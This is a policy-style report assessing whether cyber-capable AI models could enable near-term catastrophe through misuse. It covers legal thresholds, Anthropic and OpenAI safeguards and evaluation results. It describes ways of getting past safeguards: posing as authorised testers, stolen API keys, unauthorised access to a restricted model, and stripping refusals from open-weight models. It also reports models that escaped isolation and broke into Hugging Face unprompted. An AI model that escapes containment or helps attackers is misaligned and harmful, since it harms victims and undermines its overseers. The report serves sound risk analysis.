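# Aligned AI in malicious hands as a near-term catastrophic threat

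## What the question asks and what counts as a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence can do serious harm without malfunctioning. A program that finds weak points in computer systems helps engineers repair them, but it helps a criminal gang or a hostile government attack them just as readily. Researchers call the deliberate harmful use of AI "misuse", and they usually treat it separately from the worry that AI systems will escape human control. The question here is whether someone who wants to do damage could cause a near-term catastrophe using a model that has no aims of its own but is very good at breaking into computers. "Near-term" means within the next one to three years, or by about the end of 2029.

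Part of the answer depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Californian law sets the threshold at a billion dollars of damage, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets its own at hundreds of billions. A cyberattack could do well over a billion dollars of damage and still fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

### Misuse and loss of control

An aligned model reliably tries to do what its developer or user intends and pursues no aims of its own, but what they intend may be harmful. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, gives the example of people using an aligned AI, which works as designed, to wage a war destructive enough to threaten extinction. Martin classes such cases as misuse risks, because human decisions are their main cause, and separates them from "accident risks" such as a takeover by an AI that seeks power for itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023),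 in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, draw a similar distinction between malicious use and "rogue AIs", though they put cyberwarfare under the competitive race between nations and companies. An attack by a government is still misuse in the ordinary sense, because a person intends the harm and uses an AI to cause it.

Loss of control is harm from an AI that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real case, which occurred during internal tests of its models' hacking skills, for which the company had reduced the usual safeguards. The models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting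 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

If a thief had told the model to attack Hugging Face, the same intrusion would have been misuse. The technical skill is the same in both cases, but the intention comes from a different source, and that affects the remedy. Making a model more faithful to its user's wishes helps with loss of control but does nothing about a user who wants to rob a hospital. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about the company's Astra model, lists malicious users as one of two pathways to severe cyber harm that its safeguards have to cover.

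Misuse and loss of control can overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct by a model that would be extortion or theft if a human did it. A ransom campaign that a criminal starts and a model then runs alone fits that wording, but the intention behind it makes it misuse, since the model is doing what its user wants.

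A narrow model is strong in only one field, here finding and exploiting software flaws. The concept separates this danger from most other fears about advanced AI, because a model's hacking skill can be dangerous even if the model can't scheme or design a biological virus. Purely narrow models are hard to find among the strongest systems, so in practice "narrow" describes the skill an attacker uses better than it describes the whole model. Astra, for example, is a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on November 5, 2026 under the label "aligned cybersecurity agents", but its name suggests a specialised version of the general-purpose GPT-6.

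Martin ranks cyberattacks and biological weapons as the two most worrying weapons technologies in the near term, because in both cases much of the work is software, the potential damage is high, and the capability is getting easier to obtain. Martin also says that the report's scores for likelihood and severity come from intuition, so the ranking is a reason to look at the evidence. There is a good deal of evidence on cyberattacks, because criminals and governments break into computers every day.

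### How attackers break into computers

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders do things the makers never meant to allow. A mistake of this kind is a vulnerability, and so is a careless setting, such as an unchanged factory password. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break in. Developing one often takes skilled work, even when the vulnerability is already known.

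When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a patch, a corrected version of the program. The patch protects only the customers who install it, and many are slow to do so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even an organisation that installs every patch on the day it comes out is exposed to it.

An attacker usually has to combine several exploits to break into a well-defended system. OpenAI reports that in its tests, the model Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined other flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into "root" access, which gives full control of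 the machine.

Many attackers don't need a software flaw. They can use phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to get a person to hand over a password or open a harmful file. Once inside, a criminal may install ransomware, which scrambles the victim's files so that nobody can read them until the victim pays for the key. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices, often home routers and cameras, that an attacker controls together, for instance to flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

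A worm can cause a larger disaster than a gang that breaks into its victims one at a time. The gang can attack only as many victims as its staff can handle, whereas a single release of a worm can reach thousands of organisations that its author has never heard of. An AI that did the staff's work would also let the gang attack more victims.

The last distinction is between information technology, the computers that store and move data, and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and freezers. Ransomware that scrambles a water company's billing records costs the company money, but an intruder who changes how much chlorine its pumps add may make people ill. Many of the ways a cyberattack might kill large numbers of people involve operational technology. Hospitals are an exception, because losing ordinary records and scheduling systems can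 delay treatment.

### Where the law and OpenAI draw the line

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The act, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a real part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of "damage to, or loss of, property", in a single incident. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, since an earlier draft set it at 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

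The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed changes on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's approach. The amending bill uses the same two figures and single-incident condition, but it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage. A breach that destroyed $200 million of property and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would therefore fall below the threshold.

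The figures are only part of the legal definition. Under both acts, a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this covers a gang that leaves the model to run unsupervised. It excludes a gang whose members approve each step, which is a central case of misuse, even if the two attacks do identical damage. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it is enough that the model gave someone expert-level help.

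Both acts also cover only general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, so a small model built purely for hacking would fall outside them on both criteria. California's legislators knew the act left gaps. In its findings, as AGORA reproduces them, they list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction, and they warn that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The $1 billion and 50-person figures can therefore be used to judge misuse, but the full legal definition would exclude much of what the question is about.

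OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, sets a far higher bar than California does. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. If "hundreds" and "thousands" mean at least two of each, the economic threshold is at least 200 times California's and the casualty threshold is at least 40 times California's.

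The two money figures also measure slightly different things. Economic damage plainly includes the output a factory loses while its computers are down. It is less clear whether "damage to, or loss of, property" includes that lost output, which is a large part of the cost of many cyberattacks.

OpenAI uses both definitions. Its governance framework, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and the company notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. The difference makes sense because the legal figure determines which risks a developer must assess and disclose, and a low threshold is reasonable for that. The higher figure concerns which dangers should hold back a model. The higher figure may change, because Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness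 Framework, although the company was still applying it two weeks later.

On that later occasion OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them without a human directing it between stages. The label describes what the model can do, not how much damage to expect, which depends on who gets to use the model and how well their targets are defended.

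### A scale of severity

These thresholds fit on a single rough scale. The boundaries are soft, and an event can reach a rung through either money or casualties.

| Rung | Rough size | Source of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Costly crime | Up to $1 billion in damage, and no more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt | Below the SB 53 and RAISE Act figures |
| Catastrophe by the legal figures | More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
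| National emergency | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of people killed or gravely injured | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Threat to civilisation | Humanity could not recover | Hendrycks and colleagues |

The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year. A billion dollars is about 17 minutes of that output, and $300 billion is between three and four days. A billion-dollar attack could ruin a company or cripple a city's services for months, but most of the country would only read about it in the news, while a $300 billion attack would affect nearly everyone.

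Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word "existential" for the most severe level, catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. A catastrophe can cause far more suffering than a national emergency and still fall short of that. One of Martin's invented scenarios does, although Martin was looking for routes to outcomes as bad as extinction. In it, hackers backed by a rogue state release an adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system, and the failures spread through AI systems embedded across the world economy. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and economic collapse and political instability follow before experts slowly rebuild.

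Cybercrime reached the lowest level of severity long before AI models could help with it. The evidence from tests, past attacks and loss models bears mainly on the two middle levels, that is, on whether an attacker with a capable model could cause a billion-dollar event or a national emergency in the next few years. Discussion of the highest level rests mostly on argument. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, distinguishes today's threat to public safety from a possible later threat to humanity.

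### One event or a year of them

Losses can also add up without any single disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gangs carry out 500 ransomware attacks a year that cost $10 million each, for a yearly total of $5 billion. Each attack causes a hundredth of the damage that Californian law treats as catastrophic. If AI doubles the number of attacks, the total rises to $10 billion, but no attack meets the legal threshold.

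Now suppose that AI has no effect on everyday crime but raises the yearly chance of one $300 billion attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The average yearly loss rises by $2.7 billion, about half as much as in the first case, but a national emergency becomes more likely only in the second case. Growth in cybercrime is therefore weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and so is a quiet year.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or to fall within a set period. Read literally, it would count ordinary crime once enough years had passed, so any use of that figure needs to specify a period. Losses that build up over time should also be kept separate from losses that happen all at once, because victims recover more slowly when they are hit together. Five hundred victims spread over a year can each hire specialists to rebuild their systems,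 borrow money and buy new machines. If all five hundred are hit on the same morning, they compete for the same specialists and machines. Damage that hits many organisations at once through something they share, such as a software supplier, is called correlated loss.

Neither state's act defines "single incident". A worm that one person releases once is presumably one incident, however many companies it reaches. It is less clear whether it is one incident when a dozen gangs learn of the same zero-day in the same week and use it separately. When judging how bad things could get, it seems sensible to count those attacks together, since they share a cause and their victims would all need help at the same time.

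## How a well-behaved model comes to serve an attacker

The companies that make the strongest AI models work hard to keep criminals from using them. An attacker can still get a capable model's help, either by getting past those companies' safeguards or by using a model they do not control.

### Alignment, refusal and access

Trying to do what the user wants, refusing users who want something harmful, and being available only to certain people are separate properties of a model. An attacker needs a model that tries to do what its user wants, and whose refusals and access restrictions are either missing or possible to bypass.

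On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public. Separate AI programs called classifiers checked users' requests and passed any that looked like risky cybersecurity work to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted, and only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expected the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. What a stranger could do with each depended on the classifiers and on who had access.

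| Version of a model | Tries to do what its user wants | Blocks harmful hacking requests | Open only to some users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Much less | Yes |
| Open-weight model after someone has removed its refusals | Yes | No | No |

Whether a model that helps a thief counts as aligned depends partly on how "aligned" is defined. Anthropic's tests count cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, which makes their definition broader than doing what the user intends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, address this by asking whose goals the model shares, and they call that group the alignment target. A model aligned to a single user gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but one aligned to everyone with a moral claim has a reason to refuse to help with a theft, because the theft harms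 some of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore accept that alignment does not lead to misuse by definition, but they worry that in practice whoever controls the training can choose a new target, because the same methods can give a model different aims.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that alignment is what makes a model useful to an attacker. A break-in takes many steps, and a model that ignored instructions halfway through would be little help. The most useful model is one whose aims change with the user's. They are writing about future systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, and they say only that a milder version of the problem might exist today. That seems right for hacking, since an unreliable model frustrates criminals and engineers for the same reasons.

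A very capable model that firmly aims to resist misuse might be hard for anyone to use for harm. According to the paper, this possibility deserves serious consideration, but it is unclear who would want an assistant that resists instructions. Some safety researchers also want models that people can always correct, and a thief who gained control of such a model could redirect it.

### Why refusal is hard

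Suppose a programmer asks a model to look for flaws in a payment system's code. The programmer could use the answer to patch the system if they work for the payment company, or to break into it if they work for a gang. The model does the same reading and reasoning in both cases, and the two requests may be identical. Researchers call this kind of work dual use.

Once a flaw is found, a defender can often stop, but an attacker still needs an exploit, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Defenders build exploits too, for instance to confirm that a flaw is real or to rehearse an attack on their own network, so even a request for a working exploit is not enough to tell an attacker from a defender. Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities as dual use and developing exploits as "high risk dual use", and it prohibits some other uses outright, according to *Section 3*, a set of online notes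 on the company's technical report about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones in any strong model it released to the public.

Suppose one in every 1,000 requests to find flaws comes from an attacker, and a classifier stops 99% of attackers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 99 attackers and 999 honest users, and let one attacker through. Tightening the classifier to catch that last attacker would stop more honest users. If attackers and defenders wrote the same thing, no classifier could do even this well from the wording alone.

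Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that only the user's intent separates legitimate security work from crime. Companies have restricted access to the strongest cyber models partly because they can at least check who their customers are, even though the model can't observe intent.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to a dozen or so large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was more worried about the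 model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join those into complete attacks than about its skill at finding flaws.

On June 2 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it acknowledged that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It said the reason was dual use, which makes it hard for safeguards to be both strong and precise.

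Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. This seems to conflict with its earlier statement. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so they may have been nearly finished when it made that statement. A better explanation is probably that the safeguards were strong but imprecise. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it considered probably harmless, and accepted that this would annoy users. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The classifiers blocked public access to most of the model's hacking ability but left its other abilities available.

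Three days after the launch, dual use led to a dispute with the US government. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and because the company could not reliably check nationality, it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the behaviour at issue as essentially the model reading a body of code and fixing its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work and found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

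Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the matter down. But nearly 150 security leaders also objected to the order and signed a letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

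Anthropic has since widened access by vetting users and limiting what they receive. In August, it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions. In October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals into three levels of access. Its latest Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is still open only to vetted organisations. OpenAI has a similar two-tier system, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

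### Misled models and stolen access

An attacker can mislead a model about the purpose of its work. Anyone with an account can try this for little more than the price of using the model. Uren describes a hacker of doubtful skill who presented the work to Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as authorised security testing and broke into at least 14 companies with their help. The two models together flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. If the hacker's story had been true, most of that help would have been a legitimate service that security firms pay for.

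These were older models, and Anthropic notes that even the later Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block cyber requests. The case is therefore only weak evidence about how Fable 5 would have done. The model's maker can cut off this route by verifying customers, or by checking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic now keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models partly for that purpose.

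Other attackers steal access. The easy way is to steal an API key, a password-like code that lets a customer's software use a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents a criminal market in these keys and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. The key's real owner pays the bill and appears to be responsible for the activity. But the model's safeguards stay on, and the AI company can cancel the key once somebody notices the theft.

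Getting into a restricted model is rarer, and it is more dangerous because the safeguards may be off. This happened to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private Discord channel got in through a contractor's systems. One member worked for the contractor, according to Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation. The group kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic had set the model's classifiers not to block anything because it assumed only trusted defenders would use it, so the intruders' requests presumably weren't blocked either.

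Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. The incident still showed that restricted access depends on the security of every contractor and partner, and Anthropic was about to add 150 partners. Anthropic's threat report also describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated hacker who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

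Theft of the trained parameters is the worst case. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the thief could retrain the model as freely as its developer, and that no one could shut off the stolen copy. Stealing the parameters means breaking into a company that guards them closely, so probably only governments and the best criminal groups could do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that even the CIA, the NSA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches.

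### Open-weight models and states

An attacker can use an open-weight model without deceiving or robbing anyone, because the maker has published the parameters and a small amount of further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse. After publication the maker can't withdraw the model or monitor what people do with it, so anyone who wants to close this route has to do so before release.

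Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company had seen attackers switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans got in their way too much. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile phone data. Anthropic banned the account, but the government ran the finished system on its own computers with other models. This system was for surveillance, but a ban would do just as little to stop a hacking tool that its owner could run on another model.

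Companies can monitor and cut off users of commercial models, while attackers who switch to open models have to pay for the computing power themselves, according to Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). This expense constrains attackers who want to run thousands of copies at once, but matters much less to a gang that needs a few.

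Nobody knows how many attackers have switched models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may avoid them for that reason. Anthropic found no cyberattacks using Fable or Mythos-class models in the period to August 2026, but this is only mildly reassuring given that limitation, especially since Fable 5 had been available for only about two months of that period.

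The catastrophic risk from open-weight models depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released one to two months after the models it was compared with. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren thinks that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

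That seems right for ordinary crime. It is less clear for the most damaging attacks, which may depend on skill at building exploits, where Kimi was weaker and Mythos Preview made its largest advance. A one-year lead in that skill gives defenders a year to patch, but the lead may not last much longer than that. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and according to the same newsletter on Lawfare, open-weight models were somewhat likely to match Mythos 5 in a year or two. On either forecast, the skill spreads well before the end of 2029. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, could speed this up. Anthropic blocks suspected attempts partly because the resulting model might have no safeguards.

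A government can also train its own model or order a company under its power to do so. The model could be very well aligned with that state. It might help an intelligence officer break into a foreign power company and refuse the same request from a private citizen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise this possibility when they drop the assumption that the people who train a model are relatively harmless. They put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million already in 2024, which excludes most governments, but a state can also adapt an open-weight model for far less. No company can close the account of a state that runs its own model, so company safeguards are least effective against the attackers with the most money and staff. Other countries can try to limit that state's supply of advanced chips, but otherwise have to rely on better defences and the threat of retaliation.

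### Whether a dangerous model can be narrow

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and attributes its cyber skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. The phrase "narrow model" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a tool built for hacking and harmless in every other respect. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. This is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program largely means working out what the code does, as opposed to what its author meant it to do.

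If so, declining to build hacking models won't avoid the danger, because any company competing to sell a better programming assistant will tend to produce a model that is also better at hacking. Anthropic has tried to separate the two skills. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other capabilities. Opus 4.7 did turn out worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it belongs to a less capable line of models, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from that effort. With Fable 5, the company left the hacking skill in the model and put classifiers around it.

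General models may even outperform specialised ones at specialised tasks. Anthropic tested several models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in developing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models, which it had not trained for the task, did better than models dedicated to proteins. This was a single test in a field other than hacking, run by the company that sells the models that did best. But an attacker has further reasons to prefer a general model, since a break-in also involves researching the target, writing convincing messages and sorting through stolen data. Anthropic's threat report puts more weight on this help across the whole operation than on exploits alone.

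Some products are narrow. A customer who scans code with Mythos 5 sees a tool that does one job, but only the interface limits it, and anyone who reached the underlying model could use its other abilities too. Those include biology, which Anthropic restricts separately, so Mythos is not "otherwise harmless". A small model with only the hacking skill may still appear, perhaps through distillation, and it would be cheaper to run and easier to hide than any Mythos model.

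A model doesn't need aims of its own to serve an attacker. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks after the testers gave it network access and explicitly directed it to attack.

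## What controlled tests show the models can do

In April 2026, the best AI model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended company network that British government testers had simulated. By December, the testers reported that two newer models had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. No security staff were defending either network, which limits how far the results apply to real companies.

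Testers mostly use three designs. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model tries to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so success is easy to check. In tests on real software, the model looks for flaws in programs that people use, or tries to build exploits for known flaws. In a cyber range, the model tries to attack a simulated company network from start to finish. A puzzle isolates one skill, while a range also tests whether the model can keep a long plan going when some steps fail.

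### Puzzles and the length of tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its easiest puzzles suit technical people who know little about security, such as data analysts, and its hardest suit specialists with at least ten years of experience. No model could solve the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each model had five attempts at a puzzle, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the token count roughly measures how much work the model did.

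AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

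At that point the puzzles became too easy to measure the best models. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its time horizon was clearly long but couldn't be measured precisely. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the puzzles and estimated the rest. Even so, the 4.7-month figure is fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

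### Flaws in real software

A more realistic test than puzzles with known solutions is to have the model look for unreported flaws, called zero-days, in a widely used program. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and published the results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) on the day it announced the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that in about a month of testing, Mythos Preview found zero-days and built working exploits in every major operating system and web browser.

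The model can't have memorised these answers, because nobody had published them. But we can't calculate a success rate from the discoveries, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. Some discoveries were also less useful to an attacker than others. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), a secondhand summary of the results, mentions an unpatched flaw for which Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit. According to the same summary, human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, so most of its findings were probably not false alarms.

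*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview had an 83.1% success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark based on vulnerabilities in real programs. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a 66.6% success rate, so the newer model failed about half as often. A model may have seen some of a benchmark's answers during training, and Anthropic says it took steps to limit this.

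Anthropic has also tested how well models exploit flaws that already have a patch. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes. The company reports that Mythos Preview, without the source code, produced eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each exploit turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, and even one threatens every computer that has the flaw but not the patch. Anthropic's public models also built exploits when their safeguards were off, but fewer.

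A target's other protections can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Anthropic tested an earlier Claude model on the Firefox browser with the sandbox and some other security features removed, and even then the model built a crude exploit in only a few cases. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox in OpenAI's tests.

Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, got less alarming results when it tested the same model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not manage to attack fully hardened ones. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" has no standard meaning. OpenAI may also have spent more on each attempt, or known better how to get good results from its own model.

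### Simulated company networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), although AISI has since given the figure as 3 of 10.

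A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but with so few runs the improvement could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished 9 of 20 attempts between them, their scores would still differ by three or more over a third of the time. The later version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, which involves industrial equipment, and this is better evidence that it improved.

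The Last Ones was an easy target because AISI had deliberately built a route through it, nobody was defending it, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many recommended security practices, runs automated protection software on its machines, and has no planted route in. The models got network access but no passwords for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research network without human help.

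AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. The table shows them beside the earlier results.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
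| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model never fails, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again or move on to another company.

The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, 1,000 attacks would cost $168,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. The gang would first have to get hold of the model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

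The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This may matter more than the success rate, because real networks have no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

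Even so, Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than they should have had. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. There was no security team to investigate alerts or lock the intruder out.

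Other differences from real networks probably made the test harder. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which human attackers often rely on. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use, and it is unclear whether these would have helped or hindered the models.

Earlier models did much worse against defences. In 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced PACEbench, a benchmark whose scenarios range from a single vulnerable machine to systems behind defensive software. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* report later used it too. In the original experiments, the seven leading models of the time struggled with the complex scenarios, and none got past the defences. Zero Energy is a different test, so the two results don't show how fast models have improved, but the PACEbench result is not good evidence of a limit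 on current models.

### Worms built with AI

The models in AISI's ranges attacked one network at a time, but in September 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated a worm it had built with AI help. The worm spread through calls on WeChat, the messaging app almost everyone in China uses. It hijacked the victim's account even if the victim never answered, then called the victim's friends. Calif says in *WeWorm* (2026) that criminals could have used it to compromise over a billion phones or accounts. The company tested it on only three phones and reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, which has since blocked the exploit for all users.

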